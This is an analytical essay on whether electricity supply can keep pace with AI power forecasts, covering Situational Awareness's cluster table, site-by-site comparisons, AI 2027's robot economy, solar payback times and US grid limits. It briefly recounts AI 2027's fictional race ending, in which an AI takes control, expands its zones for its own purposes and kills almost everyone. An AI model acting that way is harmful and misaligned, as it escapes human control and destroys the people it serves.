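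The growth in the tables is uneven, however. The cluster adds 45 GW a year in 2029 and 2030, equal to 9% of what American plants generated in 2025. That is close to the 9.7% growth in China's power generation in 2021, when the country rebounded from the pandemic. Supplying half of the world total would require growth of 19% a year, about twice that rate.

The gas argument covers only the cluster, not this larger demand. At 0.13 kWh per cubic foot, generating 243 GW would take 45 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly two thirds of US shale gas production in 2020. Aschenbrenner considers doubling that production feasible because total US gas output had more than doubled in a decade. The gas supply might therefore be sufficient here too, but developers would need to complete about 108 GW of gas plants a year, nearly twice as much as in 2002.

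Chips could run short before electricity does. In the second table, AI uses four times TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips by 2030. TSMC had roughly doubled its capacity in five years, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would have to expand at least twice as fast. If it doesn't, there won't be enough chips to use much of the electricity in his table.

More recent projections are much lower. Ostrovsky expects that all AI data centres in the United States could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and that a single training run could need 10 GW. Aschenbrenner's single cluster would use as much power as all of those data centres combined. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

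### The forecasts for 2024 and 2026

The first rows of the cluster table have held up well. Aschenbrenner's row for 2024 lists a cluster of 100,000 H100e that needs 100 MW. xAI's Colossus 1 started with 100,000 H100e in September 2024, three months after the essay appeared, and needed about 150 MW.

Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents drawing 1 GW in 2026. In early November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, it had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 kW per chip includes cooling, so the better comparison is the whole site's power, which would be 1.5–1.7 GW for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

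The Abilene site is a better match for a single cluster than the shared Colossus 2, because OpenAI is its only user. Abilene has the computing capacity of 1.02 million H100 GPUs and needs 1.0–1.2 GW, including cooling.

The estimate that all AI will use 5% of US electricity production in 2026, equal to a constant load of 24 GW worldwide, also looks right. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for all chips sold through 2025, which corresponds to an average draw of 18–24 GW before adding chips sold in 2026. Gartner's forecast for AI servers in 2026 comes to 5–6% of US production once cooling is included.

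A forecast of 5% for the United States alone would have been too high. Gartner expects dedicated American AI data centres to use about 1.5% of the country's electricity in 2026. The largest American data centres of all kinds, including those that handle email and photos, used only 1.8% in the year to April 2025, according to a Harvard study reported in CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*. The study's lead author thinks this figure is probably too low.

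### Who is building 10 GW, and by when?

The next prediction to check in Situational Awareness is a 10 GW cluster with 10 million H100e in 2028. No site under construction is close to that size. The table lists the largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks, followed by larger projects that companies have announced.

| Site or project | Planned power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 GW (IT) | 2027 |
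| Meta Hyperion | 1.6 GW (IT) | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | 1.75 GW (IT) | 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 1.9 GW (IT) | 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.3 GW (IT) | 2028 |
| OpenAI's US Stargate sites combined | over 9 GW | 2029 |
| OpenAI and SB Energy campus, southern Ohio | 8 GW, then 10 GW | about 2031 for 8 GW |
| Stargate UAE | 5 GW | no date for the full site |

Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW with cooling, roughly a quarter of the 10 GW forecast for a single cluster in 2028. The five tracked sites, which belong to competing companies, together have 9.1 GW of IT power, or about 11 GW with cooling, so a 10 GW cluster would take nearly all of it. The gap is a little smaller in computing capacity, because Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e would be more than a third of the forecast 10 million.

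Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that begins in early 2027 could still open in 2028. If the record for site power keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will have about 6.6 GW of IT power at the end of 2028. That would be nearly three times as large as anything now under construction, but still below 10 GW with cooling included.

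Only one project in the table, in Ohio, was announced at 10 GW on a single campus. OpenAI leased the campus in August 2026 from SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia is backing the financing for the first 5 GW (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). By October the stated plan was to reach about 8 GW over five years. The 10 GW and 8 GW figures may measure different things, since 8 GW of computing equipment would need nearly 10 GW with cooling.

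Either way, the campus would reach the size of Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster around 2031, three years later than he projected. It would still be growing by 1.6 GW a year, faster than the average output of the Three Gorges Dam grew. The 9.2 GW gas plant that will supply the campus is the kind of project he proposed. It will be about a third larger than the biggest power station in the United States today.

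OpenAI could reach that scale sooner by linking its other sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 GW for the company's American Stargate sites by 2029, up from 0.3 GW in April 2026. If OpenAI trained one model on all of them, the cluster would be about a year behind the forecast. But those sites also have to serve ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, so OpenAI is unlikely to use all that power for a single training run.

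## The robot economy after 2027: electricity that doubles every year

In one of AI 2027's two endings, robots and factories run by AI build more robots and factories, and this robot economy doubles in about a year or less. The scenario gives no figure for the robot economy's electricity use. If that demand starts at 10 GW at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, then by 2033 or 2034 the robot economy would have to add electricity faster than the world ever has. Once it is as large as today's human economy, it would have to add about 20 times the world record in a single year. Solar power built with today's methods could barely double every year using only its own output, and it couldn't double every six months.

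### What happens in the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the robot economy in what they call the race ending. By mid-2028 an AI system far more capable than any human effectively runs the leading AI company and advises the government. To speed up their military build-ups, the United States and China create special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI build the first factories, following its instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

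If the zones were fully self-sufficient, their economy would double in about a year. Trade with the human economy makes it faster, especially early on, when there is a lot of existing equipment to buy or take apart. A footnote by Kokotajlo and colleagues says that economic growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, starting from an economy that doubles every twenty years. That gives a doubling time of

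20 years ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months.

By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all of them and large parts of the ocean. It then spreads factories and solar panels across prairies and ice caps for about three months, until the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

Solar panels are the only power source in this part of the scenario, apart from a footnote that mentions fusion as a possibility. The electricity figures below are therefore inferred from the growth rates and don't come from the scenario.

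Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* that a working robot draws about 1 kW. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, which would need 12 GW if they worked around the clock. The factories, mines and smelters around them would add to that, so 10 GW at the end of 2028 is a low starting estimate.

### When the additions pass the world record

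If each unit of output takes the same amount of electricity, the supply has to double as fast as the economy. A supply that starts at 10 GW and doubles every year has to grow by 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 GW in successive years. The table compares this with a six-month doubling time, and with an economy that needs half as much electricity per unit of output and so starts at 5 GW.

| Added during the year (average GW) | Doubling yearly | Doubling every six months | Doubling yearly, half the electricity | Doubling every six months, half the electricity |
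|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 2030 | 20 | 120 | 10 | 60 |
| 2031 | 40 | 480 | 20 | 240 |
| 2032 | 80 | 1,920 | 40 | 960 |
| 2033 | 160 | 7,680 | 80 | 3,840 |
| 2034 | 320 | – | 160 | – |

The record for new electricity supply built worldwide in one year is an estimated 150–190 GW of average output. If the robot economy's electricity use doubles every year, it needs about that much new supply in 2033 and 1.7–2.1 times as much in 2034. If its use doubles every six months, it first exceeds the record in 2031, by a factor of 2.5–3.2.

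Halving the electricity used per unit of output delays each of these points by one doubling time, which is a year in the slower case and six months in the faster one. In the faster case, the robot economy still passes the record in 2031, at 1.3–1.6 times the record.

A larger starting point could bring forward the year in which additions pass the record from 2034 to 2031. AI 2027's data centres already need 62 GW at the end of 2027. If the robots and the computers that control them together need 62 GW a year later, yearly doubling adds 62 GW in 2029, 124 GW in 2030 and 248 GW in 2031.

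Efficiency gains could keep electricity demand flat only if electricity per unit of output halved every time the economy doubled. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) simulate how much power AI computing in the United States will need under different rates of progress in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. In their fastest case, efficiency doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, which they consider an extreme assumption because it leads to implausibly low demand. Applied to the whole robot economy, that rate would lengthen the doubling time for electricity only from one year to 21 months.

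Heavy industry has less room than computing to become more energy-efficient. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, a ratio that has hardly changed in decades. Their energy use per tonne can therefore fall by only about half. Switching factories from burning coal, oil and gas to using electricity would also raise the electricity needed per unit of output.

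### A doubling as large as the world's power supply

The world generates about 3,500 GW on average, given that China produces about a third of the total. If the robot economy grows as large as the human economy and uses electricity at the same rate, its next doubling has to add another 3,500 GW:

over one year: 3,500 ÷ (150 to 190) ≈ 18–23 times the record

over six months, against half of the yearly record: 3,500 ÷ (75 to 95) ≈ 37–47 times as much.

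If the robot economy needed half as much electricity per unit of output, both ratios would halve, to 9–12 and 18–23.

Growing from 10 GW to 3,500 GW takes about eight and a half doublings, which would last until mid-2037 if power use doubles every year, or early 2033 if it doubles every six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say when the two economies become equal, but their story seems to move much faster. For the robot economy to use 3,500 GW by the start of 2030, it would have to use 1,750 GW a year earlier with yearly doubling, or 875 GW with six-month doubling. Either figure is at least 14 times the power of all the AI data centres in the scenario at the end of 2027.

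The claim about the ocean implies even more, if the robots use that space to collect sunlight. The solar panels in Binder's calculation deliver about 40 W per square metre on average, so covering 1% of the ocean would supply about 144,000 GW, roughly 40 times what the world generates now. With yearly doubling, half of that would have to come online during 2029, which is about 400 times the world record. The claim may not be meant literally, and the scenario comes with an explicit warning that its uncertainty grows as the story goes on. But a robot economy that starts small at the end of 2028 and doubles once a year would be nowhere near filling the ocean by early 2030.

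### Why the authors expect output to double in a year

Kokotajlo and colleagues begin with the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligent AIs could convert factories about five times as fast. The converted factories would first make robots, which would help build better factories, which would make better robots. The robot economy would stockpile mining machines and solar panels before it outgrew the mines and power plants that people had built.

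Their estimate of the growth rate comes partly from car production. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes 750,000 cars a year weighing about two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes in total. To estimate the weight of the factory, they compare its floor area with that of the Empire State Building:

365,000 tonnes × (4.5 ÷ 2.77 million square feet) ≈ 590,000 tonnes.

By this estimate, the factory produces its own weight in cars in about five months. The estimate is considered cautious because a skyscraper should weigh more per square foot than a car factory. However, the comparison counts only the last stage of production. The steel, glass and batteries in the cars come from other plants, which would also have to double.

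They also point out that plants and insects can double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and suggest that a mature robot economy might eventually double as fast. The comparison doesn't help much with electricity. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, handles the problem of the missing suppliers better. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces human labour with robots and computers. He then calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. Even without new technology, output would double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays well under two years, and reinvesting only half of the output lengthens it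 to 20 months. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The present US economy would need several years to get there, and its electricity supply would lag behind. He estimates that generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. American plants now generate an average of 506 GW, so even at this slower pace, the first doubling would add about 127 GW a year and the second 506 GW a year. Those additions are 2.4–4.5 times and 10–18 times the American record from 2002.

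In AI 2027, the robot economy starts much sooner, producing robots at a rate of 12 million a year about twelve months after superintelligence arrives. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years, but he assumes AI that only matches human workers.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a related argument and adds that growth would speed up as the robots multiplied. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Starting from 10 GW and a one-year doubling time, demand would then reach 3,500 GW in about two to seven years, instead of the eight and a half it would take at a constant growth rate.

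In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought divide that transformation into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots replicate without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. The researchers also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources might set.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a self-replicating factory powered by solar panels would need too much energy to double as fast as Forethought thinks.

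### How quickly solar panels can pay for more panels

A solar panel adds nothing to the energy supply until it has generated as much energy as it took to make. The time this takes is its energy payback time. If a solar-powered economy spends a fixed share of its electricity on building more solar power, then

power added per year = existing power × share reinvested ÷ payback time in years.

Growth at this rate is exponential, so

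shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time ÷ share reinvested,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that new panels start working immediately and never wear out, so real growth would be slower.

Binder gives two energy payback times for current technology. Large installations of today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. His input-output tables, which trace the energy used along the whole supply chain, give 1.57 years for solar power. The table applies the formula to both payback times.

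| Payback time | All electricity reinvested | Half reinvested | A quarter reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 1.57 years | 13 months | 26 months | 52 months |

If solar panels take one year to generate the energy used to make them, the robot economy could double yearly only by using 69% of its electricity to build new solar power. If they take 1.57 years, it couldn't double yearly. In either case, it couldn't double in six months, or even in the seven to eight months implied by AI 2027's growth figures. Location also matters, because panels that take one year at the 23% capacity factor of large American solar plants would take about 1.8 years at China's 13%.

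When Binder includes the machines, steel and buildings this economy needs as well as electricity, the shortest doubling time for the solar-powered version is 17 months. With the current mix of energy sources, mostly fossil fuels, it is about seven months. AI 2027's pace is therefore close to the limit for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels, uses today's production methods and reinvests everything. AI 2027 does say that the robot economy grows too fast to avoid pollution.

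The payback limit matters little at first, because the human economy can supply the energy to make the panels. With a payback time of one year, making panels that deliver 10 GW takes as much energy as they generate in a year, or 0.3% of the world's electricity. The 320 GW added in 2034 would take 9%. But adding 3,500 GW would take as much electricity as the world now generates in a year, so by then the robot economy would have to supply most of the energy for its own growth.

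Better panels could remove this limit. Binder sketches a panel made of thin plastic film, unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick. It would need to last only one year, because a fast-growing economy would soon have many more panels. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After accounting for production delays and the energy used to build the factories, he gets a shortest doubling time of 16 days.

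Nobody has built such a system. The best cells of the type Binder proposes reach 28% efficiency in the lab, close to what he needs, but one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. He doesn't put much weight on the exact figures, though he thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust. He is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does. Six-month doubling doesn't violate any known physical limit, but with solar power it depends on technology that AI would still have to develop.

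### Solar factories for the first years

The table assumes that solar would supply all of the robot economy's new electricity, and compares the panels needed with the 833 GW of solar cells that Chinese factories made in 2025. The lower figures use the American capacity factor of 23% and the higher ones China's 13%.

| New electricity needed in the year (average GW) | Panels needed (GW) | Share of Chinese cell production in 2025 |
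|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43–78 | 5–9% |
| 20 | 87–156 | 10–19% |
| 40 | 174–313 | 21–38% |
| 80 | 348–625 | 42–75% |
| 160 | 696–1,250 | 84–150% |
| 320 | 1,391–2,500 | 170–300% |
| 3,500 | 15,200–27,300 | 1,800–3,300% |

With yearly doubling, existing factories could make enough solar panels for the robot economy's first four years, and for a fifth in sunny places. But other buyers already use most of these panels, so the zones would have to outbid them or expand production early. With six-month doubling, the 480 GW added in the third year would need 2,100–3,750 GW of panels, or 2.5–4.5 times China's 2025 production.

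Batteries could run short before solar panels do. Supplying 10 GW day and night from solar takes about 35 GW of four-hour batteries, more than twice what American developers installed in 2025. The zones could get by with fewer batteries if they ran the factories that use the most power only while the sun shines, but the expensive machines in those factories would then sit idle for much of the day.

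### Objections to explosive growth

One reader of Binder's work thinks chip production could also limit growth, if not immediately then after several doublings, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that building more chip factories can compensate for long delays, though he admits he hasn't studied the industry in detail. The reader wasn't convinced that extra spending could expand the supply chain fast enough.

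Another reader pointed out that four hours of battery storage isn't nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, and noted that batteries can be expensive. He also finds that the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves while growing fourfold. He expects substitutes for oil, but at today's costs an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

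Consumer demand might also limit this growth. One reader asked who would want a new car every other day, and argued that as long as humans remain in control, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more things. Another replied that factories can keep building factories without any consumers, and that countries in an arms race have no natural limit on what they want to produce. The first reader considered this a special case, but it is the case AI 2027 describes, since the zones begin as part of a military build-up and the AI later expands them for its own purposes.

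Some work may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That growth would take the robot economy from 10 GW to 200 GW, well below what the world generates today. He also doubts that regulation could stop the growth everywhere, because any country that allowed it would soon become much richer than the others.

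In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these arguments. A forum user who shared the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

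## What it shows when a forecast exceeds the record

Several forecasts of AI's power demand imply that electricity supply will have to grow faster than it ever has. That is a reason to doubt them, but how good a reason depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Meeting the forecast requires a certain amount of new supply each year.
2. The record is the most that anyone has added in a year.
3. The most that anyone has added is close to the most that anyone could add.

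If all of these are true, a forecast above the record will probably be wrong. The argument is strongest for dates a year or two away, because developers would already have to be building the plants. It is weaker for 2030 and later, and it leaves out the electricity that existing plants could supply.

### Existing plants can meet some of the new demand

A power grid needs enough plants for the few hours a year when consumption peaks, so many stand idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much constant new demand the existing US system could serve if the new customers used less during peak hours. It adds load to each of 22 regional grids, which together have 95% of the country's peak demand, until the total would exceed the peak that planners already prepare for.

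| Share of their yearly electricity use that new customers give up | New demand that fits (GW) | Average length of a cutback (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 2.5 |

Even the lowest figure is well above the 45 GW that Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to add by 2030. In nearly 90% of the hours when power is cut back, the new customers could keep at least half their power. Data centres have begun to show that they can make some of these cuts. According to S&P Global, an Nvidia system has cut power use by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work, though some hours would require a much deeper cut.

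Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines and the time plants need to start up, and they warn that their result doesn't mean the country can stop building. *US Grid Constraints*, a study by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that spare capacity for customers who need power at every hour is close to zero and will be negative by 2027. The two estimates are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether data centres can reduce their use when the grid is most strained. New demand could therefore exceed the necessary construction by anywhere from zero to about 76 GW, depending mostly on whether data centres can cut their use by the equivalent of 22 hours a year.

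This spare capacity is available only once, whereas a forecast requires new supply every year. If half of RAND's projected AI capacity is in the United States, the country has to supply another 130 GW from 2028 to 2030. Using all the spare capacity in those three years would leave

(130 − 76) ÷ 3 = 18 GW a year

for new plants, and the record ratio against the 2002 gas boom would fall from 0.8–1.5 to 0.3–0.6. In practice, data centres that open before 2028 will already have taken some of the 76 GW. For the robot economy of AI 2027, the adjustment makes no difference, since 76 GW is 2% of the supply it would eventually have to add in one year.

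Existing plants may end up running harder to meet new demand. In the higher-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), developers can't bring substantial new generation online by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants make up the difference. A demand forecast can therefore come true even if construction stays far below the record, but plants would burn more fuel and emit more, and the grid would have less spare capacity.

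### Did the United States build slowly because it needed little?

American power plant construction was slow for most of the past two decades, but so was growth in demand. Ostrovsky points out that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. If developers had been unable to keep up with demand, prices should have risen. On this view, the plants completed in a typical recent year reflect how much electricity customers wanted, and the country could have built far more.

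A long period without growth can also reduce the ability to build. Additions may have been low at first because little new capacity was needed, and later because the industry had become less able to build it. CSIS describes an industry whose business practices, policies and regulation have all adapted to slowing growth since the mid-1970s. The median wait to connect a plant to the grid also rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

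Demand is now rising, so the past two years offer a test. In the year to September 2026, American developers added 62.3 GW of renewables and batteries, more than 20 times the net increase in fossil-fuel and nuclear capacity, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. Batteries made up 18.2 GW of this, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). That leaves 44 GW of renewables. If a fifth of that was wind and the rest solar, the average output is

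35 GW × 23% + 9 GW × 33% ≈ 11 GW.

The fossil-fuel and nuclear plants add at most 3 GW, bringing the 2026 total to about 12–14 GW, compared with 11–13 GW from the plants completed in 2025. Total capacity additions, including batteries, rose from 53 GW to about 65 GW, but the electricity they can deliver over a year hardly changed. The comparison slightly understates the 2026 additions, because the fossil-fuel and nuclear figure subtracts plants that closed.

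Buyers wanted more power. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions where power plants commit to be available in a future year. The 2027/28 auction fell 6.5 GW short of the reserve target, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report, and the 2028/29 auction fell 6.8 GW short, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). Wholesale prices in the region were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before. An independent market monitor cited by Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, although some observers blame PJM's forecasts.

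Slack demand therefore can't explain the low additions of 2025 and 2026. It might still explain the earlier ones, because two years is too short for developers to respond fully. Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gas plant takes at least four years in total. They expect developers to add less than 10 GW of gas a year in 2026 and 2027, with growth only from 2028. A plant that a developer started planning when *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024 would open in mid-2028 at the earliest.

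It is already fairly certain how much conventional gas capacity the United States can have by the end of 2027, the date in AI 2027, but how much the country could build with several years' notice is still an open question.

### Solar records fell quickly

Solar power is the usual counterexample to treating a record as a limit. For years forecasters expected annual installations to level off, but installations kept growing. China added 174 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2021 and 543 GW in 2025, with solar accounting for most of the increase. A 2021 forecast that annual additions would triple would have come true within four years. The increase in average output was smaller, but the average output of plants added in 2025 was still more than a third higher than that of plants added in 2024, the previous record year.

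Solar panels are mass-produced, so a country can install more of them as soon as factories make more. A large gas plant is a single construction project that takes years and depends on a few suppliers. A record for a mass-produced technology that has grown every year is therefore likely to fall soon, whereas the American record from 2002 has stood for more than two decades.

Solar doesn't always beat forecasts. American developers installed 27.2 GW of large solar plants in 2025, down from 30.8 GW in 2024 and below the 32.5 GW that the EIA had expected, according to PV Tech's *EIA* (2026). The article attributes much of the slowdown to uncertainty about federal policy, which growing factory output doesn't remove.

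### Money and demand were ample, and construction still lagged

Companies building AI data centres have increasingly turned to on-site power plants, known as behind-the-meter power. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for such plants, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026. Yet they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026.

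Cost doesn't explain the difference. A plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, while Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the same gigawatt can earn an AI company $100 billion a year at a gross margin of 90%:

$5 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 90%) ≈ 0.056 years, or 20 days.

Holbrook and colleagues' revenue figure is very high, but even at a tenth of it the plant would pay for itself in under seven months. They consider paying twice as much for faster delivery an easy choice for such a buyer.

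The 75 GW includes many orders that are only months old, so most of the gap is probably construction time. Some of it comes from problems that money solves slowly, if at all. Air permit delays forced Oracle's Project Jupiter and a Nebius data centre in New Jersey to switch to fuel cells. A late gas pipeline also delayed Jupiter, and labour shortages are getting worse. Smaller developers also struggle to get financing, because lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible schedule, and the developer needs money for equipment deposits before it can offer that schedule.

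Equipment has been less of an obstacle than many expected. The number of manufacturers with orders for several hundred megawatts of off-grid data-centre power rose from 12 to 22 in a year, largely because buyers turned from big turbines to smaller engines. One OpenAI campus in Texas will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Use of engines like these could grow more like solar has, if permits and fuel supply keep up.

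The same problem has a longer record on PJM's grid. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects that had fully signed grid connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name refused permits, supply-chain delays and failed financing as the main causes.

### A forecast below the record can also fail

China could meet many of these forecasts at the pace it has already reached, but that does little for American data centres. According to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, Goldman Sachs analysts expect China to have spare power capacity in 2030 of more than three times the electricity demand of all the world's data centres. They warn that a lack of similar capacity could hold back construction in the United States. A forecast that is low relative to the Chinese record shows that people can build at that speed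 with China's suppliers, planning system and grid.

Even a country's own record can mislead if it was set with a different technology. American developers set their record in 2002 by building gas plants, when turbines took about half as long to arrive as they do now. Most of what they build today is solar power and batteries, which contribute less than gas plants during shortages.

Grid planners use effective load-carrying capability (ELCC) to measure roughly how much dependable capacity a plant adds to the grid. A plant's ELCC falls as more plants of the same kind open. New solar plants produce during the same hours as existing ones and add little after sunset. Four-hour batteries prevent most shortages at first, but once there are enough of them, the remaining risk comes from shortages that last longer than four hours. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give new solar plants no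 credit when they calculate how much dependable capacity they need.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030, for all customers together. In AI 2027, American data centres add 23–27 GW of demand in 2027. That is 0.4 to 1.0 times what the gas boom could supply, but at least one and a half times the forecast gain in dependable grid capacity. On-site plants and flexible data centres would have to cover the difference, even if all other customers used no more power than before.

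### How much of what companies schedule opens on time?

Announced projects are a poor guide to supply in a given year. Historically, about 72% of American data centres scheduled to open within a year did so on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank now expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and 50% of that scheduled for the next two years. Shortages of equipment and workers are the most common causes of delay. Developers also apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so some of the planned capacity would not be built even without delays.

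Goldman Sachs still expects rapid growth. Data centres added 8.5 GW of capacity in 2025, and the bank lists 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. It calls these figures scheduled, but the one for 2026 seems to allow for delays already:

2.2 GW opened in the first quarter + 11.5 GW expected after delays = 13.7 GW.

If the 36.3 GW figure for 2027 already accounts for delays, data centres will add that much capacity that year, and companies have scheduled about twice as much. If 36.3 GW is the original schedule, about half of it, or 18 GW, will open on time, which would still be more than double the 2025 total.

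Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 41 GW in 2026, which fits the higher reading. The extra 25 GW is about twice what the plants completed in 2025 can supply and 0.5–0.9 times the 2002 record. The bank's forecast, which is based on building schedules, has almost the same American increase for 2027 as AI 2027 does, although the bank counts the actual draw of all data centres rather than AI capacity at its full rating.

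Power plants also run late. In mid-2025, developers planned to add 64 GW during that year, according to EIA's *developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). They completed 53 GW, or 83%. For solar, they had finished 12 GW by June and planned another 21 GW by December, but completed only about 15 GW, or 72%, of what they had planned for those six months.

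Most late plants eventually open. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, an Environmental Defense Fund report (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), found that developers cancelled only 2.9% of planned fossil-fuel capacity and 4.7% of planned clean capacity during 2025. Developers have made much less progress with gas plants on data-centre sites. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, only about a fifth of these projects in the United States have started clearing land or building.

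For a forecast with a date, delay alone can make a large difference. Epoch AI's projection of 50 GW for American AI in 2030 assumes growth of 58% a year. If every project opened a year late, the total in 2030 would be

50 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 32 GW.

The forecast would be 58% too high for 2030 and exactly right for 2031.

### Is power the limit on AI growth?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In its other study of AI growth, CSIS finds that the industry can probably overcome limits on financing and chips, and considers power the most serious challenge. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Energy Connects, says that the availability of power, not chips, now determines how fast developers can proceed.

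Writers at Epoch AI are more optimistic. Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with data centres, because power costs little compared with chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could get around local power shortages by spreading a 10 GW training run across data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW to spare. One of the plants, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. The fibre network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But according to the article, these plants probably couldn't offer that much power, because the grid relies on them at peak times. The example is stronger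 evidence that one company can find 10 GW than that the whole industry can find 100 GW.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "constraint", because power can be the scarcest input and still grow fast enough for the forecast. Epoch AI's feasibility study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, identified power as the limit that AI developers would probably reach first, but found that training runs could feasibly keep growing at their usual rate until 2030.

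Forecasters disagree mainly about how much spending more can speed up construction. SemiAnalysis gives the most detailed account of the grid's problems, yet it forecasts that annual data centre additions in the United States will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. The 2030 figure is 1.6–3 times the 2002 record, or 1.1–2.1 times if data centres draw 70% of their capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this is possible because they expect on-site plants to power well over half of new data centres from 2028.

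The IEA is much more cautious about on-site power. It expects on-site gas plants to supply 15–27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States, and doubts that they are a faster route for data centres at scale. A site without grid backup needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. With that margin, the 75 GW already on order could meet 44–58 GW of demand. The IEA's range would be right if only about a quarter to three fifths of these orders were running by 2030.

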